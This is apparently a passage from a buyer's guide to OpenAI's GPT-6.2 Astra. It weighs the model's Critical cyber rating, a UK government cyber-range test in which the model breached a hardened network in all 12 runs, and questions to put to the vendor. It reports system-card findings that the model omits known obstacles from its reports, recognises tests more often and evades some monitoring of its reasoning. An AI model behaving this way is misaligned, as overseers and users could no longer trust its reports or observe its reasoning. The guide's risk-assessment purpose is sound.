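Of the 15 entries, nine are supported only by OpenAI's own statements, two have outside support, and four are blank because the information is not public. Both entries with outside support depend on the same cyber test. Three of the four blanks concern what OpenAI would do if the model turned out to be more dangerous than the company thought. The counts aren't a score, because a buyer could split the cyber test into three rows and appear to have more outside evidence.

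Nobody at OpenAI has signed this form, so it isn't an attestation yet. A buyer can send it to OpenAI to correct, complete and sign, which should take less time than filling in a blank form.

Several of OpenAI's nine statements are unflattering. A company has little reason to invent a loss of jailbreak resistance or a model that leaves obstacles out of its reports, so a buyer can probably believe these problems exist, though it is harder to judge how large they are. Mowshowitz gives OpenAI credit for admitting the self-improvement finding, but he expects the extra monitoring and alignment checks would not be enough "if it mattered most".

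A "Critical" capability rating is a warning, but it is also advertising for a powerful model, and OpenAI's customers include security teams. A developer could be tempted to overstate this kind of danger, which is one reason the outside test is useful.

The form also needs the date of the card it cites. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), about the previous model, on 3 September and revised it six days later. OpenAI clarified which alignment tests it had built after training and added that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. A vendor that had copied the first version into a form on 4 September would have left out that caution.

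### The cyber rating

OpenAI's wording for this rating became firmer over the summer. In August the company wrote that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber ability in GPT-6 Astra, which was then unreleased. *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that OpenAI had paused the model about a month before its release because it triggered safety protocols. On 1 September OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was the first to meet the Critical threshold. GPT-6.2 Astra is therefore the second generation at this level.

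The Preparedness Framework defines Critical in almost the same words that OpenAI's legal framework uses for its top cyber tier, so a vendor that cites either one makes roughly the same claim. A model meets the definition if it can either exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real systems or carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given a general goal.

The AI Security Institute tested the claim on a cyber range, a simulated network built for hacking exercises. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of the institute's earlier ranges, which imitated a small, weakly defended company. The new range, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, according to Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security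 Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

The AI Security Institute deliberately left an exploitable weakness in its earlier ranges but planted none in Zero Energy. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the purpose as finding out whether a model can discover and exploit a route that nobody put there. Success in Zero Energy is more informative because the model had to find a mistake that the designers and reviewers had missed, whereas it can get into a range with a planted flaw by checking for the kinds of flaw that testers tend to plant.

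| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. These costs cover only the use of the model, not a real attacker's other expenses. GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run stopped because of an unrelated infrastructure problem, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). This is a good way to report an excluded run, since readers can see that counting it as a failure would still leave 11 successes out of 12.

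According to Constantin, the models worked out theories about where the network might be weak, tested them, and made or fixed tools when they needed them. The institute had seen no model do this in earlier ranges. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

### What the result supports

Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence about this network. If the model's true success rate on Zero Energy were below about 78%, it would succeed in all 12 runs less than 5% of the time (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05). The results are much weaker evidence about networks in general, because all 12 runs attacked the same one. Another company's network might have an easier mistake, or none that Astra could find.

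The institute concluded that its results support the Critical rating for both Astra models. The results best fit the second part of the definition, because the models attacked a hardened target from start to finish without help. The first part requires success against many real systems, which a test on one simulated network can't establish.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside security company Irregular, describes tests of the older model on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". The improvement is large, but the results leave some doubt about whether GPT-6 Astra could exploit flaws "of all severity levels" in many critical systems. The newer model may do better, and a buyer can ask whether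 Irregular has tested it.

The rating is well supported overall, because a model has to meet only one of the definition's two parts. A buyer should accept that, without its safeguards, GPT-6.2 Astra can, for about the price of a hotel room, break into at least some well-defended networks by itself.

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol are easy to confuse. GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, failed every attempt in the institute's published test. That test didn't include GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI also rates as Critical. If a vendor offers GPT-6.2 Sol and says that "Sol" failed the British government's hacking test, the claim is about the older model.

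### What it leaves open about the product

The institute switched off the cyber safeguards and states that its results don't reflect public use. The customer's version has those safeguards, so the test shows which capabilities they need to block but not how well they block them. The form's only public evidence of how well they work is OpenAI's admission that jailbreak resistance had got worse before it adjusted the models. Mowshowitz describes the problem as partly mitigated.

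The safeguards matter more because an attacker who could bypass them would need only a few hundred dollars for each attempt. A thief who stole the weights wouldn't have to bypass the safeguards, so the security of the weights also affects people who never buy the model. OpenAI introduced stricter isolation and encrypted saved copies of the model for GPT-6 Astra, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

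No security team was defending the simulated network. A real team might notice an intruder within 15 hours and shut it out, and the test doesn't show whether Astra would have gone undetected. But real defenders can miss intrusions too. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports that CISA's teams broke deep into two critical infrastructure organisations, and only one detected and contained the first intrusion. Two organisations are too few to estimate a detection rate, but a buyer can't assume that an active defence would have changed all 12 results.

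The third condition is a mistake by the testers. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error gave the model more initial access than the institute had intended. Attackers usually have to gain their first access themselves, for example with a stolen password, and the test provides less evidence about that stage. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access and still failed, the error can't fully explain Astra's success. Repeating the test without the error would show how much the extra access helped.

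Finally, the institute tested a pre-release version between 10 and 13 November, a few days before the launch. The released model may be identical, but the buyer needs OpenAI to confirm it. An accurate entry for this row would read:

> A pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards off broke into the AI Security Institute's simulated network in all 12 runs on 10–13 November 2026. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model extra access at the start. These runs did not test the product with its safeguards on.

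A shorter version, "Rated Critical, confirmed by the UK government", would omit every condition that matters to a customer, even though it is arguably true.

### Five questions to send

A buyer that deals directly with OpenAI can send it these questions. Anyone who buys through another company should ask that company to pass them on.

1. *Is the version you sell identical to the one the AI Security Institute tested in November, and if not, what changed?* A change to the filters would leave the capability result intact. Further training might not.
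2. *With the safeguards on, what share of harmful cyber requests got through in your latest test, who played the attacker, and how long did they have?* The answer should cover the model after OpenAI adjusted its refusals. An outside tester's figure would be worth more than OpenAI's.
3. *Which loss-of-control tier does the model fall into, and did it behave differently when it suspected a test?* In its legal framework, OpenAI describes a Tier 2 model as one that can reliably evade detection, including by monitors of its written reasoning. The system card reports that Astra has become better at this in some tests, which isn't the same as doing it reliably. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory, so it may not have a firm answer.
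4. *Who can restrict the model or roll it back on a Sunday, which version would we get, and how long did your last drill take?* The obvious earlier version is GPT-6 Astra, which is also rated Critical and solved the same range. Going back to it might fix a fault in the new model's behaviour but would do little about its hacking ability.
5. *Who accepted the remaining risk, under what foreseeable conditions would it stop being acceptable, and will you tell us if one of them occurs?* OpenAI promises in its framework to write those conditions down, so it should be able to answer without new work.

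The second and fourth questions matter most because the form has no outside evidence about the safeguards and no evidence at all about a rollback.

### A marketing firm

Suppose a marketing firm with 40 employees wants Astra to draft copy, summarise customer research and prepare slides. It should buy.

The firm's purchase of Astra barely changes anyone's exposure to a catastrophic attack. A criminal who wants to misuse Astra can try to open an account without the firm's help, and the firm's own network faces the same attackers whether or not its staff use the model. The blanks in the form do the firm little harm. If OpenAI withdrew Astra, the staff could use another model or write the copy themselves.

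The firm's main concern should be the entry about leaving out known obstacles. Astra might summarise a campaign without mentioning that one advertising platform's figures had failed to load, and the client could then spend money based on an incomplete total. Staff should check important figures against their source, as they should with any model. The firm can send OpenAI the five questions, but it has no reason to delay the purchase until it gets a reply.

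If the firm let Astra publish advertisements or spend clients' budgets without approval, it would need a spending limit and a person to approve each campaign, but still not an audit of OpenAI. It could also consider GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI presents as the everyday model, though avoiding the Critical rating would not be a reason to switch.

### An electricity operator

If a regional electricity operator wants an agent built on Astra to read grid alarms and propose switching steps for an engineer to approve, the operator should wait.

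An operator should want at least one outside check of the model for an agent this close to the equipment. One now exists, and it found that the model can break into a hardened network. The agent would also start with legitimate access to part of the operator's systems, somewhat like the extra access the models received by mistake in the test. Because reading alarms is harmless work, a filter that looks for harmful requests might find nothing to block if the agent worked around an obstacle on its own initiative.

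Nothing in the form shows that Astra would do this. OpenAI reports that it behaves about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but also that it recognises tests more often, evades some monitoring better and is more likely to omit obstacles from its reports. Each of these makes a good test score less reassuring, and an engineer who approves switching steps needs to know about obstacles. The operator also doesn't know how quickly OpenAI could restrict the model, or whether the control room would get any warning.

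Three pieces of evidence would justify changing the decision to "buy with conditions":

- an outside test of the released version with its safeguards on and the agent's tools connected, in a simulated control network with people defending it
- behaviour results that show separately what the model did when it suspected a test
- a dated rollback drill, and a fallback that the operator has tried in its own control room

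In the meantime, the operator can run the agent on recorded alarms, on a computer with no route to the grid, and compare its proposals with what the engineers did. This would show whether the product is useful enough to justify getting the rest.

The best argument against waiting is that attackers won't wait. A model that can break into a hardened network for $168 threatens the operator whether or not the operator buys anything, and defenders may need the same abilities to find their own weak points first. This is a good reason to use AI for security testing, but it doesn't apply to an agent that proposes switching steps. On 5 November, OpenAI announced a separate model for security work in *GPT‑6 Cyber*, trained to find exploitable flaws within limits that researchers set. Organisations can apply for it through the Daybreak programme. The operator could consider using it on copies of its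 software, away from the live grid, but the model has its own system card and would need its own form.

Some of the defence requires no AI. On the day the institute published its results, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their cyber risk. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* summarises the agency's advice to IT teams as exposing less to the internet and installing security fixes within hours. The operator can start reducing its internet exposure immediately. Installing fixes within hours is harder in a control room, where engineers have to test a fix before they install it on equipment that can't stop.
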